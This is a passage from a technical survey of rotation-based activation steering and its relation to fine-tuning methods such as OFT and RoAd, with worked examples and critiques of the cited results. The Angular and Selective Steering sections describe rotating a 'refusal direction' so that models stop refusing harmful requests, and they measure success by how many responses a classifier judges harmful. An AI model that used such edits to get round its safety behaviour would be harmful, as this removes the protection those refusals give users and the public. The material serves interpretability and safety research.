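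Rotating h in a fixed plane moves only the part of h that lies in that plane. The alternative is to rotate in the plane of h and b, the plane that vector addition uses. Turning h all the way to b in that plane replaces the whole activation with |h| b and erases everything else it encoded. Vu and Nguyen compared the two choices in steps of 10 degrees around the full circle. For Gemma-2-9B, the perplexity of the steered text averaged 2.2 with the fixed plane and 8.3 with the plane of h and b. At the worst angle, it was 2.3 with the fixed plane and 35.1 with the plane of h and b. Benchmark scores in the plane of h and b fell at most angles but recovered near 90 degrees. This fits the explanation, since at 90 degrees the edit removes the component along b and leaves the rest of the direction intact.

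Steering also depends on the choice of plane. When Vu and Nguyen used a plane defined by two random directions, steering had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

### Fixed-offset and target-angle rotation

Write P = b b^T + c c^T, so that Ph is the part of h inside the plane. Fixed-offset rotation turns every activation by the same angle φ. It replaces h by Rh, where R is the orthogonal matrix from the background section for a rotation in the plane of b and c, with φ as the angle. Target-angle rotation turns each activation by whatever amount brings it to a chosen angle θ:

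```
h' = h - Ph + |Ph| u,   u = (cos θ) b + (sin θ) c
```

The formula replaces the part of h inside the plane with a vector of the same length pointing along u. P and u can be computed in advance, so the method doesn't need to calculate the activation's original angle.

Vu and Nguyen also define an adaptive version, which applies the target-angle formula only if h has a positive component along b. It leaves all other activations unchanged.

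For example, suppose a space has three coordinates, the first along b, the second along c and the third outside the plane. The activations (4, 3, 12) and (-3, 4, 12) both have length 13. Their projections onto the plane both have length 5, at angles of about 37 and 127 degrees from b.

| Edit | First activation | Second activation | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 12) | (-3, 4, 12) | 7.07 |
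| Fixed offset of 90° | (-3, 4, 12) | (-4, -3, 12) | 7.07 |
| Target angle of 90° | (0, 5, 12) | (0, 5, 12) | 0 |
| Target angle of 90°, adaptive | (0, 5, 12) | (-3, 4, 12) | 3.16 |

All the edits preserve length, but only the fixed offset preserves the distance between the two activations. The target-angle formula sends both to the same point, so no later step can recover the difference between them. It is therefore not an orthogonal transformation, even though it rotates each activation. It is also not linear, because a linear edit would send -h to the negative of what it sends h to, while this formula gives both the same part |Ph| u in the plane. Of the two edits, only the fixed offset can therefore be folded into the weights.

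The two edits also behave differently when repeated. Applying a 90-degree offset twice rotates the activation by 180 degrees, but rotating it to the same target a second time leaves it unchanged.

The whole vector turns by a smaller angle than its projection in the plane does. The fixed offset of 90 degrees turns the full activation (4, 3, 12) by only 32 degrees, because most of the activation's length lies outside the plane.

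### Steering emotions and refusal

Vu and Nguyen tested two pairs of emotions, sadness with happiness and anger with calmness. They steered a model in steps of 10 degrees as it responded to ordinary instructions, and a second model scored the emotion in each response.

In the sadness–happiness plane, the happiness score was low at 0 degrees and rose gradually until 140. It fell between 290 and 310 degrees and stayed low for the rest of the circle. When asked how it was feeling today, the model answered "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." at 0 degrees. At 50 degrees it wrote a melancholy reflection on being a collection of bytes, at 100 it described sunlight through a window, and at 230 it wrote that it felt fabulous. The answer at 0 degrees lacks capital letters, so the rotation seems to have altered style along with mood.

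Anger followed a similar pattern. The score was high from 0 to 50 degrees, fell between 60 and 120, and stayed low up to about 180. Sample answers went from fuming at 0 degrees to frustrated at 90 and peaceful at 140, then back to irritated at 250. These tests show that changing one angle can adjust an emotion gradually. Vu and Nguyen don't name the model, and they report no benchmark scores for these tests, so any loss in the model's other abilities is unknown.

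Their main experiments concern refusal, which many steering papers test because it is easy to detect. They steered six instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In all six, refusal of harmful requests rose along one arc of the circle and fell along the opposite arc, with partial and evasive answers in between. The effect was weakest in Gemma. In a separate comparison, vector addition with carefully tuned coefficients did about as well as rotation. Rotation's advantage there was that it was easier to tune, because an angle has a limited range while each layer's coefficient can be any number.

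To measure side effects, Vu and Nguyen ran tinyBenchmarks at every 10-degree step. The suite has six tests of 100 questions each, covering science, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, arithmetic and truthfulness. At most angles, scores stayed close to those of the unsteered models and sometimes exceeded them. But the standard error of a score on 100 questions is about 4 or 5 points, so small losses would be hard to detect. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped on all the tests between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suspect that its rotation plane also contains some unrelated feature. Its arithmetic score dropped partly because it often found the right number but did not format it as the strict grader required.

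These results are for the adaptive version, and the adaptive rule may explain much of them. Activations from harmless prompts tend to have a negative component along the refusal direction, and the rule leaves such activations unchanged. Benchmark questions are harmless, so the method may have barely changed their activations in many layers.

Without the adaptive rule, both 3B models produced incoherent text across a wide range of rotation angles. Llama-3.2-3B gave refusal phrases in various languages and Qwen2.5-3B gave them mostly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. Vu and Nguyen report that the larger models stayed coherent at every angle. The adaptive version slowed text generation by less than 4%.

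### Spherical Steering

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, gave up the fixed plane and turned each activation directly toward a target direction μ. They find μ from questions paired with true and false answers, by taking the average activation for each kind of answer and scaling the difference to length 1. If θ is the angle between h and μ, the edit covers a fraction t of it:

```
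h' = |h| · [ (sin((1 - t)θ) / sin θ) · h/|h|  +  (sin(tθ) / sin θ) · μ ]
```

This is spherical linear interpolation, a standard tool in computer animation. With θ = 90 degrees and t = 1/3, the activation turns by 30 degrees. The plane is again the plane of vector addition, and for any t below 1 one can get the same result by adding a μ and rescaling, with

```
a = |h| · sin(tθ) / sin((1 - t)θ)
```

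In the example, a is 0.58 times |h|, so the coefficient grows with the activation, which removes the unevenness between layers. An additive method can do the same without rotation by making the added vector proportional to |h|.

The fraction t comes from what You and colleagues call a confidence gate. Let s be the cosine of the angle between h and μ. Their formula compares two probabilities and simplifies to

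```
δ = -tanh(κ s)
t = 0                        if δ ≤ β
t = α (δ - β) / (1 - β)      if δ > β
```

An activation that points away from μ has a large δ and turns further. The constant κ sets how sharply the gate responds, β sets the threshold and α caps the strength. For instance, with β = 0.3 and α = 0.8, an activation with δ = 0.65 moves 40% of the way to μ. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses the same gate and rotation to steer models toward particular human values.

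You et al. averaged three multiple-choice measures on TruthfulQA. Their method raised this average from 38.2 to 53.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.2 to 51.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best alternative for both models was putting five worked examples in the prompt, which reached 42.1 and 46.3. They also had judge models rate free-form answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and multiplied the two rates. Their method raised this product from 48.2 to 54.6 for Llama and from 74.4 to 77.8 for Qwen, while ITI lowered it to 40.3 and 67.8.

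Stronger rotation had a different effect on multiple-choice and free-form answers. You and colleagues raised α step by step while steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| α | Right choice (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.4 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 96.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 59.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.6 | 37.1 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
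| 0.8 | 44.4 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

At full strength, almost all of the model's answers were evasive, which counts as truthful but uninformative. Every activation kept its exact length throughout, so preserving length is not enough to protect a model's answers. A likely reason is that as t approaches 1, every activation the gate selects ends up pointing along μ, and whatever else distinguished one token from another disappears.

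The gate limits this damage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the product fell sharply beyond α = 0.6 when every token was rotated by the same fraction, but stayed stable up to α = 1 with the gate. Additive edits can also be gated. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) compares a selective rotation for safety steering with a matched additive edit, and both barely change the activations of harmless prompts.

Results also depend on the choice of μ. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions, from one that best separates two classes of text to the plain difference between their averages. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than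 the best direction for detecting the concept. The same held for rotation in the four cases where it could reach the required level of disturbance. This supports You and colleagues' choice of μ. It casts only limited doubt on Householder pseudo-rotation's use of a probe, because Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detection directions from a formula and did not test trained probes.

*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes COAST, a later method that does not confine the rotation to a two-dimensional plane. COAST fixes how strongly the activation should point along the target direction. Among the activation directions that meet this condition, it looks for the one expected to disturb other features least.

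### Selective Steering

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) returns to Vu and Nguyen's fixed plane, but it replaces the target-angle formula with the fixed-offset matrix and edits only some layers. To choose them, it projects the average activation of each class onto b and edits a layer only if the two results have opposite signs, as with 2 and -1 but not 3 and 1. In early layers the two classes often overlap, so a rotation there has no clear feature to act on. The adaptive rule in Angular Steering cannot correct for this because it relies on the sign of the component along b, so it tends to rotate both classes where both averages are positive.

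| Method | Plane | Size of the turn | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder pseudo-rotation | The activation and the probe vector | A trained network predicts it | Those on the wrong side of the hyperplane |
| Angular Steering | One fixed plane | Whatever reaches the target angle | All, or those with a positive component along b |
| Spherical Steering | The activation and μ | A fraction of the angle to μ | Those the gate selects |
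| Selective Steering | One fixed plane | The same for all | All, in layers where the averages have opposite signs |

Dang and Ngo justify the first change by arguing, mistakenly, that the target-angle formula fails to preserve length. Their proof considers a target of 0 degrees, shows that the formula changes h, and concludes that the length must have changed too. But a target of 0 degrees means turning the activation toward b, not leaving it in place. For example, the formula takes (4, 3, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and both have length 13. The formula always preserves length because h - Ph is perpendicular to u. If the fixed offset works better, this may be because it keeps different activations distinct.

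They tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each method, they took the angle at which a classifier judged the most responses harmful and ran five of the tinyBenchmarks tests at that angle. They also measured repetition, the share of four-token sequences in the output that repeat an earlier one, averaged over all angles. The table shows results for four of the models, with the five benchmark scores averaged.

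| Model | Score, unsteered | Score, adaptive Angular | Score, Selective | Repetition, adaptive Angular | Repetition, Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6 | 20.0 | 58.0 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Selective Steering kept the scores almost unchanged in all four, and its advantage was largest where Angular Steering did serious damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, Angular Steering did little damage, and Selective Steering's output was slightly more repetitive.

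Some of the comparisons are less reliable. Dang and Ngo report identical refusal results for vector addition and for Angular Steering without the adaptive rule, for every model and measure. Two different methods are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other. Dang and Ngo also report that Gemma-2-9B repeated itself almost continuously without the adaptive rule, whereas Vu and Nguyen report coherent text from the same model. Differences in implementation may explain this.

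Dang and Ngo tried to separate the effects of their two changes on three models. With the matrix, editing every layer ended nearly all refusals, as did editing only the selected layers. But a classifier judged only 28% to 55% of the responses harmful when every layer was edited, compared with 68% to 85% for the selected layers. They also report that editing every layer made the text of smaller models less coherent. Editing only early layers or a random half had almost no effect. Keeping the selected layers but switching to the target-angle formula also removed nearly all of the effect. However, they used the same number of degrees in both formulas, even though the matrix turns an activation by that angle and the target-angle formula turns it to that angle. The best number for one may not suit the other. They ran no benchmarks in these tests, so it remains unclear which of the two changes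 protected the benchmark scores.

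## A fixed rotation and a weight update as one operation

Selective Steering multiplies activations by a constant orthogonal matrix while the model runs, and OFT multiplies weights by one beforehand. For a single linear layer the timing makes no difference, because matrix multiplication is associative:

```
W(Rx) = (WR)x      rotate the input, or store WR
R(Wx) = (RW)x      rotate the output, or store RW
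```

If W = diag(2, 1) and R is a rotation by 30 degrees, rotating the input (1, 0) gives (0.87, 0.5), and applying W then gives (1.73, 0.5). The stored matrix WR has rows (1.73, -1) and (0.5, 0.87) and maps (1, 0) to (1.73, 0.5) in one step. If the layer also adds a bias vector, rotating the output rotates the bias too, but rotating the input does not.

### Training with the rotation on the input

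OFTv2 relies on the first of these two equations. The original OFT recomputed WR at every training step, which takes nd² multiplications for a layer with d inputs, n outputs and a dense R. Qiu and colleagues rotate the input first and then apply W, which takes d² + nd. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, that is 34 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

These counts assume a single input vector. A training step computes WR only once but Rx for every token. With a dense R, the two orders require the same amount of computation when a step has as many tokens as the layer has outputs. The single-vector counts are therefore a poor guide to actual training time.

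The abstract of the OFTv2 paper reports training up to ten times as fast as with the original OFT, and the conclusion reports over ten times. The body reports a smaller gain. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions, OFTv2 trained three times as fast and used a third of the memory. Qwen2.5-7B is the largest model that the original OFT can fine-tune on one 80 GB H100 GPU.

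Rotating the input also suits compressed models, because it leaves the weights untouched, while rotating the weights themselves would mean decompressing them first. With 4-bit weights, OFTv2 trained slightly faster than LoRA (3 hours 19 minutes against 3 hours 25 minutes for Qwen2.5-7B), but it was slower at full precision.

The two sides of the equation are exactly equal only before rounding, and a 4-bit file cannot store WR exactly. An input-side rotation preserves a neuron's length, which no entry can exceed, but rotations do not generally preserve the range of the individual weights. For example, turning the neuron (1, 1) by 45 degrees can give (1.41, 0), whose largest entry is 41% bigger. Qiu and colleagues rely on that range being preserved when they argue that OFT loses less from rounding than LoRA does. They kept the adapters separate from the compressed weights in their tests because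 merging tends to reduce accuracy, so their 4-bit scores do not measure how well a merged model would do.

### One rotation for several matrices

The match is less complete for a whole transformer block. The query, key and value matrices all read the same normalised vector x. Rotating x at runtime gives all three the same rotation, while OFT can learn a different one for each:

```
runtime rotation:   W_Q R x,     W_K R x,     W_V R x
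OFT:                W_Q R_Q x,   W_K R_K x,   W_V R_V x
```

A runtime rotation of x is therefore OFT with the three rotations forced to be equal. In ordinary OFT the rotations can differ, so with blocks of 32 the three matrices need 190,464 parameters instead of 63,488. The gate and up matrices of the MLP also share an input, so the same applies to them.

Rotating the inputs to the query and key matrices separately can change an attention head's scores in ways that a shared rotation cannot. Leaving aside the rotations that encode position, the score between tokens i and j is x_i^T M x_j, where M = W_Q^T W_K. A shared rotation turns M into R^T M R, and separate rotations turn it into R_Q^T M R_K. Suppose M is the identity, so that each token scores highest with tokens that resemble it. A shared rotation then leaves every score unchanged, because R^T R = I. But in two dimensions, rotating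 only the query inputs by 90 degrees reduces every token's score with itself to zero.

A stored matrix also acts on every token, while an operator can limit a runtime rotation to some of them.

### A rotation in one plane as a rank-2 update

Multiplying W by a rotation can be rewritten as an addition, the form that LoRA uses:

```
WR = W + W(R - I)
```

For a rotation by the angle f in the plane of b and c, the formula from the background section gives

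```
R - I = (cos f - 1)(b b^T + c c^T) + (sin f)(c b^T - b c^T)
```

This matrix sends every vector perpendicular to the plane to zero. It therefore has rank 2 (unless f is a whole number of full turns), and W(R - I) has rank at most 2. Inside the plane it acts as the 2 by 2 matrix

```
G = [ cos f - 1    -sin f    ]
    [ sin f        cos f - 1 ]
```

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures its overall size. Since b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, R - I has the same norm as G:

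```
‖R - I‖² = 2(cos f - 1)² + 2 sin² f = 4 - 4 cos f = 8 sin²(f/2)
‖R - I‖  = 2√2 |sin(f/2)|
```

The norm is 0.25 at 10 degrees, 2 at 90 degrees and 2.83 at 180 degrees. For comparison, the identity matrix in 4,096 dimensions has norm 64.

How much the weights change also depends on how strongly W responds to the plane. G is 2|sin(f/2)| times an orthogonal matrix, so

```
‖W(R - I)‖ = 2 |sin(f/2)| · sqrt(|Wb|² + |Wc|²)
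```

The 30-degree rotation of diag(2, 1) changes the weights by 1.16 in the Frobenius norm. If W maps both b and c to zero, rotating in their plane leaves the weights unchanged, even if the angle is 180 degrees.

The update can be written as a LoRA correction BA, where the two rows of A are b^T and c^T, B is W [b c] G, and [b c] is the matrix with columns b and c. A rank-2 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,384 learned numbers. The rotation has about half as many, 8,193, because only b, c and the angle are learned, and B is computed from them and W.

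Unlike LoRA, the rotation cannot introduce a new output direction, because its B contains only mixtures of Wb and Wc. It can only redirect the layer's existing responses to b and c. Yuan and colleagues' chains of reflections have the same limitation. A rotation in k separate planes gives an update of rank at most 2k.

Conversely, *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes each term of a LoRA correction as conditional steering. Each column of B is a direction to add, and the matching row of A determines how much of it to add for a given input. In these terms, a one-plane rotation adds two directions, in amounts that depend on the input's components along b and c.

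Other edits to a layer's input h also have equivalents in the weights:

| Edit of h | Equivalent change to the layer Wh | Rank of the change to W |
|---|---|---|
| Add a d | Add the constant vector a Wd as a bias | No change to W |
| Remove the component along d | Subtract W d d^T | At most 1 |
| Fixed-offset rotation in one plane | Add W(R - I) | At most 2 |
| Target-angle rotation | No fixed equivalent | |
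| Any edit with an input-dependent gate | No fixed equivalent | |

*Why Steering Works* (2026) uses the first row to treat activation steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. This is accurate for a constant vector but not for all steering, as the last two rows show. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives a more careful account, deriving the low-rank update for linear edits in several directions at once and noting that a gate makes the update depend on the input. It adds that an exact match at one layer does not make the edit equivalent to a LoRA adapter trained throughout a nonlinear network.

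### RoAd, a method in both families

Liao and Monz (2024), in *3-in-1*, proposed a method that people can use either as fine-tuning or as steering. RoAd, short for 2D rotary adaptation, divides the outputs of a layer into neighbouring pairs and learns one angle for each pair:

```
z = R(Wx),   R = diag(R_1, R_2, ..., R_(n/2)),

R_i = [ cos θ_i   -sin θ_i ]
      [ sin θ_i    cos θ_i ]
```

They chose rotation after a pilot study suggested that fine-tuning changes the angles of activations more than their lengths. After training, the developer can store RW as a single matrix. (Liao and Monz write the layer as W^T x, so their merged matrix appears as WR^T.)

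The RoAd paper calls RoAd a special case of OFT with blocks of size 2, but OFT rotates the input and RoAd rotates the output. Pure RoAd therefore keeps the singular values of W but not the angles between its neurons, so the hyperspherical-energy argument for OFT does not apply to it.

The versions that Liao and Monz tested are not orthogonal either, because they also learn scaling factors. RoAd1 learns one angle and one scaling factor for each pair of outputs, so it has n parameters for n outputs. It scales different pairs by different amounts, which generally changes the singular values.

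RoAd2 gives each row of the 2 by 2 block its own angle and factor, so the block can be any 2 by 2 matrix. With factors of 1 and angles of 0 and 90 degrees, for example, both rows are (1, 0), and the block discards the second coordinate. RoAd4 gives each of the four entries its own angle and factor. This doubles the parameter count again, to 4n, but allows no new matrices. Consistent with this, RoAd2 and RoAd4 scored almost the same on most tests.

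An operator can also leave R separate and apply it at runtime. This takes only two elementwise multiplications, one with the output y and one with the rearranged vector (-y_2, y_1, -y_4, y_3, ...). Keeping R separate is useful when a server handles requests that need different adapters. In a test with eight such requests per batch, RoAd generated text about twice as fast as LoRA.

Liao and Monz also interpret RoAd as an intervention on a subspace. In a distributed interchange intervention, researchers run a model on two inputs and replace part of one activation, h, with the corresponding part of the other, s:

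```
h' = h + P^T(Ps - Ph)
```

The rows of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the chosen subspace. If the swap changes the model's answer in the expected way, that is evidence that the subspace carries the concept under study. Liao and Monz write RoAd in a similar form:

```
Rh = h + R(h - R^T h)
```

The right-hand side expands to h + Rh - RR^T h, which equals Rh only if RR^T = I. The formula therefore holds for the pure rotation but generally fails for the scaled versions. It also uses no content from a second input, so the resemblance is mostly in form.

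RoAd acts on each pair of coordinates separately, so different pairs can learn different tasks. In one experiment, Liao and Monz used RoAd1 only for steering, editing the last prompt token's activation after the sixteenth block of LLaMA-7B. They trained half of the pairs on 1,000 English prompts with German completions and the other half on 1,000 English instructions with answers.

With both halves active, the model answered an English question about the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with a correct German sentence, but other samples were worse. With only the German half active, it sometimes replied in English. These few examples show that the combination can work, but not how reliably.

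RoAd did well for its size on standard tests. The table gives average scores, and the GLUE scores are for RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019.

| Test | LoRA | RoAd1 | RoAd2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 84.7 | 85.6 | not reported |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 44.0 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 51.9 | 52.2 |

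RoAd1 trained 0.02% of the LLaMA models' parameters, while LoRA trained about 0.7% to 0.8%. But Liao and Monz took the LoRA scores from earlier papers, which raises the doubts about tuning that Li and colleagues later examined. For RoAd on LLaMA, Liao and Monz evaluated the model after every pass through the data and reported the best result. Every version in the table also includes scaling, so these scores don't isolate the effect of rotation.

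RoAd1's speed advantage over the original OFT was clearer. A hundred training steps on LLaMA-7B took 25 seconds with RoAd1 and 1,249 seconds with OFT using 2,048 blocks. A 2 by 2 rotation needs only a sine and a cosine, while the original OFT inverted a matrix for every block, a step that OFTv2 has since removed.

### An approximate match for general weight updates

Most fine-tuning does not multiply the weights by a fixed rotation, and a whole MLP is not linear. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked how closely an activation edit can imitate a general weight update in a gated MLP. Let h be the MLP's input, and write

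```
m = σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h
p = σ'(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h
q = σ(W_gate h)
```

so that the output is W_down m. The vectors p and q record how sensitive m is to changes in the two reader matrices' outputs. For small changes, one can ignore products of changes and keep only the first-order terms:

```
change the input by Δh:
  W_down [ p ⊙ (W_gate Δh) + q ⊙ (W_up Δh) ]

change the weights:
  (ΔW_down) m + W_down [ p ⊙ (ΔW_gate h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_up h) ]
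```

The two brackets have the same form. Adila and colleagues conclude that the only difference is the extra term (ΔW_down) m, but the brackets agree term by term only if W_gate Δh = ΔW_gate h and W_up Δh = ΔW_up h. In Llama-3-8B, these conditions give 28,672 equations for the 4,096 coordinates of Δh.

Only the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP's output have to match, and a Δh chosen separately for each activation can often make them match, even with the extra term. But such a Δh is a complicated function of h that neither a fixed vector nor a fixed rotation can produce.

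An edit after the MLP can reproduce the extra term more directly. Adila and colleagues instead edit the residual stream after the whole block, because the MLP's output accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of the block's output in a Llama model. Their method adds a learned low-rank function of the activation h after every block. The linear version replaces h with (I + W_2 W_1)h, where W_1 and W_2 are small learned matrices. A fixed rotation R in one plane is the rank-2 case where W_2 W_1 = R - I.

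### How the skip connection separates the two

Even with this edit, steering and fine-tuning can each express changes that the other cannot, because of the skip connection, which carries a block's input unchanged to its output. In a simplified block with output x + W_2 F(x), where W_2 now stands for the writer matrix, changing W_2 changes the W_2 F(x) term but not x. Steering the output multiplies both terms by the same matrix.

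Adila and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which x and F(x) both lie on the first axis. F is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

```
original block:   (x + F(x),        0)
fine-tuning:      (x + α_1 F(x),    α_2 F(x))
steering:         (β_1(x + F(x)),   β_2(x + F(x)))
both together:    (γ_1 x + γ_2 F(x),  0)
```

Suppose we want the first coordinate of the output to be |x|. At x = -1, F(x) is zero, so fine-tuning W_2 leaves the output at -1 instead of the required 1. Steering would need β_1 = -1 at x = -1 and β_1 = 1/2 at x = 1, so no single value works. Combining the two methods does work. Fine-tuning first moves F(x) to the second axis, giving (x, F(x)), and a steering matrix with rows (-1, 2) and (0, 0) then gives (-x + 2F(x), 0), whose first coordinate is |x|.

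The same example shows that rotating a writer matrix differs from rotating the stream. With x = 1, the original output is (2, 0). Rotating the stream by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), which has the same length. Rotating only W_2 by 90 degrees leaves the skip connection's contribution unrotated and gives (1, 1), which is shorter. The layer-level equation still holds for W_2's own output, but that output is only part of the stream.

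In tests by Adila and colleagues, a linear edit came close to full fine-tuning. They used three commonsense benchmarks, two mathematical ones and ListOps, which consists of nested list operations. They chose the learning rate on validation data and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning in percentage points. ReFT is an earlier method that also learns edits to the residual stream.

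| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Post-block steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | -2.2 | -6.5 | -0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | -1.7 | -10.9 | -0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | -4.7 | -0.9 |

Post-block steering trained 0.04% of the parameters in these models, compared with 0.41% to 0.45% for LoRA. But LoRA was ahead on Qwen, so steering did not consistently beat it, contrary to the abstract. LoRA's deficit on Gemma comes entirely from ListOps, where it scored 12.2 points below full fine-tuning. On the other five tests, LoRA averaged slightly above full fine-tuning.

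Adila and colleagues also applied ReFT to the residual stream at every layer, so the location of the edit cannot explain the large gap between ReFT and post-block steering. One difference is that ReFT requires the rows of its projection to be perpendicular and of length 1, while post-block steering does not. If this constraint caused the gap, orthogonality hurt in this case. However, constraining the projection is not the same as making the whole edit a rotation.

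Training the weights and the edit together helped less than the theory might suggest. Adila and colleagues found that the weights and the edit learned much the same directions unless their outputs were forced to be perpendicular. With that constraint, joint training beat a LoRA adapter with slightly more parameters in five of nine comparisons, by at most 0.6 points, but lost in three and tied in one.

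### From weight updates to steering vectors

Kunda and colleagues translate in the other direction, from LoRA corrections to constant steering vectors. They start with one correction ΔW_k for each behaviour and scale it by a strength s_k, so the adapted matrix is W + s_1 ΔW_1 + ... + s_n ΔW_n. The activation h' at a later point in the network is then a smooth function of the strengths:

```
h'(x, s) = h(x) + J(x) s + r(s)
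```

Each column of J(x) is the rate at which one behaviour's strength changes the activation, measured at zero strength. It serves as a steering vector for that behaviour. The remainder r(s) is the error, and Taylor's theorem bounds it:

```
|r(s)| ≤ ½ · (sum over coordinates i of max ‖H_i‖) · |s|²
```

H_i contains the second derivatives of coordinate i with respect to the strengths, and the maximum runs over all strengths between zero and s.

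A second error arises because J depends on the prompt, while a steering vector should not. Kunda and colleagues average J over many prompts. They prove that the mean squared difference between J and this average is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between two activations in the data and Q is an upper bound on how fast J changes between activations.

Averaging the shifts that a rotation produces can remove its whole effect. Rotating the activations (4, 3, 12) and (-4, -3, 12) by 90 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates moves each a distance of 7.07, but in opposite directions. The average shift is therefore zero, and a steering vector made from it would do nothing.

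Kunda and colleagues tested three behaviours: answering through elaborate analogies, answering in bullet points, and using archaic language. They requested every combination of these and used trained classifiers to check whether each requested behaviour appeared. To improve the vectors, they used HeRD-Merging to merge the LoRA corrections. This procedure adds correction terms for combined behaviours and penalises estimates of the two errors. The table gives the average percentage of successful checks.

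| Model | Best other steering method | First-order steering, one layer | First-order steering, all layers | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.2 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 31.3 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

Averaged over the three models, first-order steering at one layer reached 46.4%, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. Most of that lead comes from Qwen. Using the merged weights directly reached 79.9%. Steering at every layer narrowed the gap to the merged weights for Qwen but not for Mistral. The tests set each behaviour's strength to either 0 or 1, and a first-order approximation may not be accurate at full strength.

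## When a runtime rotation can be made permanent

Folding a runtime rotation R into a single linear layer only requires replacing its weight matrix W with WR. In a whole transformer, the fold is exact only if three conditions hold: the edit is the same linear map for every token, the stored matrices can absorb it, and every operation between the edit and those matrices commutes with the rotation, meaning that the order in which they are applied doesn't change the result.

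### The edit must be a fixed linear map

A stored layer applies one matrix, and at most one bias vector, to every token of every prompt. It computes f(h) = Ah + a, so

```
f(h) + f(-h) = 2a
```

for every h. Target-angle rotation violates this. It replaces the part of h inside the steering plane, Ph, by a vector of the same length along a fixed direction u:

```
f(h)         = h - Ph + |Ph| u
f(h) + f(-h) = 2 |Ph| u
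```

No matrix and bias can reproduce an edit that rotates every activation to a fixed target angle in a plane. With a matrix and bias, the outputs for h and −h always add up to twice the bias, but under this edit their sum varies with |Ph|, the length of h's projection onto the plane. For example, if the plane is spanned by the first two coordinates and the target is 90 degrees, the outputs for (4, 3, 12) and its negative add up to (0, 10, 0). Doubling the activation to (8, 6, 24) changes the sum to (0, 20, 0).

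A real model may never produce both h and -h, but less contrived activations also show that target-angle rotation can't be written as Ah + a. Any function of that form sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their results. Target-angle rotation sends both (4, 3, 12) and (-3, 4, 12) to (0, 5, 12), so it would have to send their midpoint, (0.5, 3.5, 12), to (0, 5, 12) as well. It sends the midpoint to (0, 3.54, 12) instead.

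A more general test covers the other steering methods that preserve length. Suppose that Ah + a has the same length as h for every h. Setting h = 0 shows that a = 0. The matrix A then preserves dot products as well, because lengths determine them:

```
x^T y = (|x + y|² - |x|² - |y|²) / 2
```

So A is orthogonal, which means it preserves the distance between any two activations. A length-preserving edit that changes any such distance therefore has no fixed equivalent. The adaptive version of Angular Steering has none because it changes the distance between the two example activations from 7.07 to 3.16. Spherical Steering has none even without its gate, because it moves activations on opposite sides of μ closer together. Householder pseudo-rotation has none either, because it leaves activations on one side of a hyperplane unchanged and turns the others toward that side.

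Edits that act only on some tokens, such as the last token of the prompt, also cannot be folded, because a stored matrix acts on every token. Restricting an edit to some layers does not prevent folding. Selective Steering meets the condition of acting on every token, because it picks its layers before the model runs and applies one matrix to every activation there.

### The weights must be able to absorb it

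A rotation R is easiest to make permanent when it is applied directly after a normaliser. Only the input matrices of the next attention or MLP block receive the rotated vector Rx, so one can fold R into the weights by storing W_Q R, W_K R and W_V R for attention, or W_gate R and W_up R for an MLP. The fold is exact and does not involve the skip connection.

A rotation of the residual stream itself is harder to make permanent, because the skip connection carries the rotated stream to every later layer. Let the edit replace h by Rh after some block, and let RMSNorm(h) = G N(h), where G is the diagonal matrix of gains and N only divides by the root mean square. As in QuaRot, the weight matrices that take the normalized stream as input first absorb G. This leaves only N, which commutes with the rotation, so N(Rh) = R N(h).

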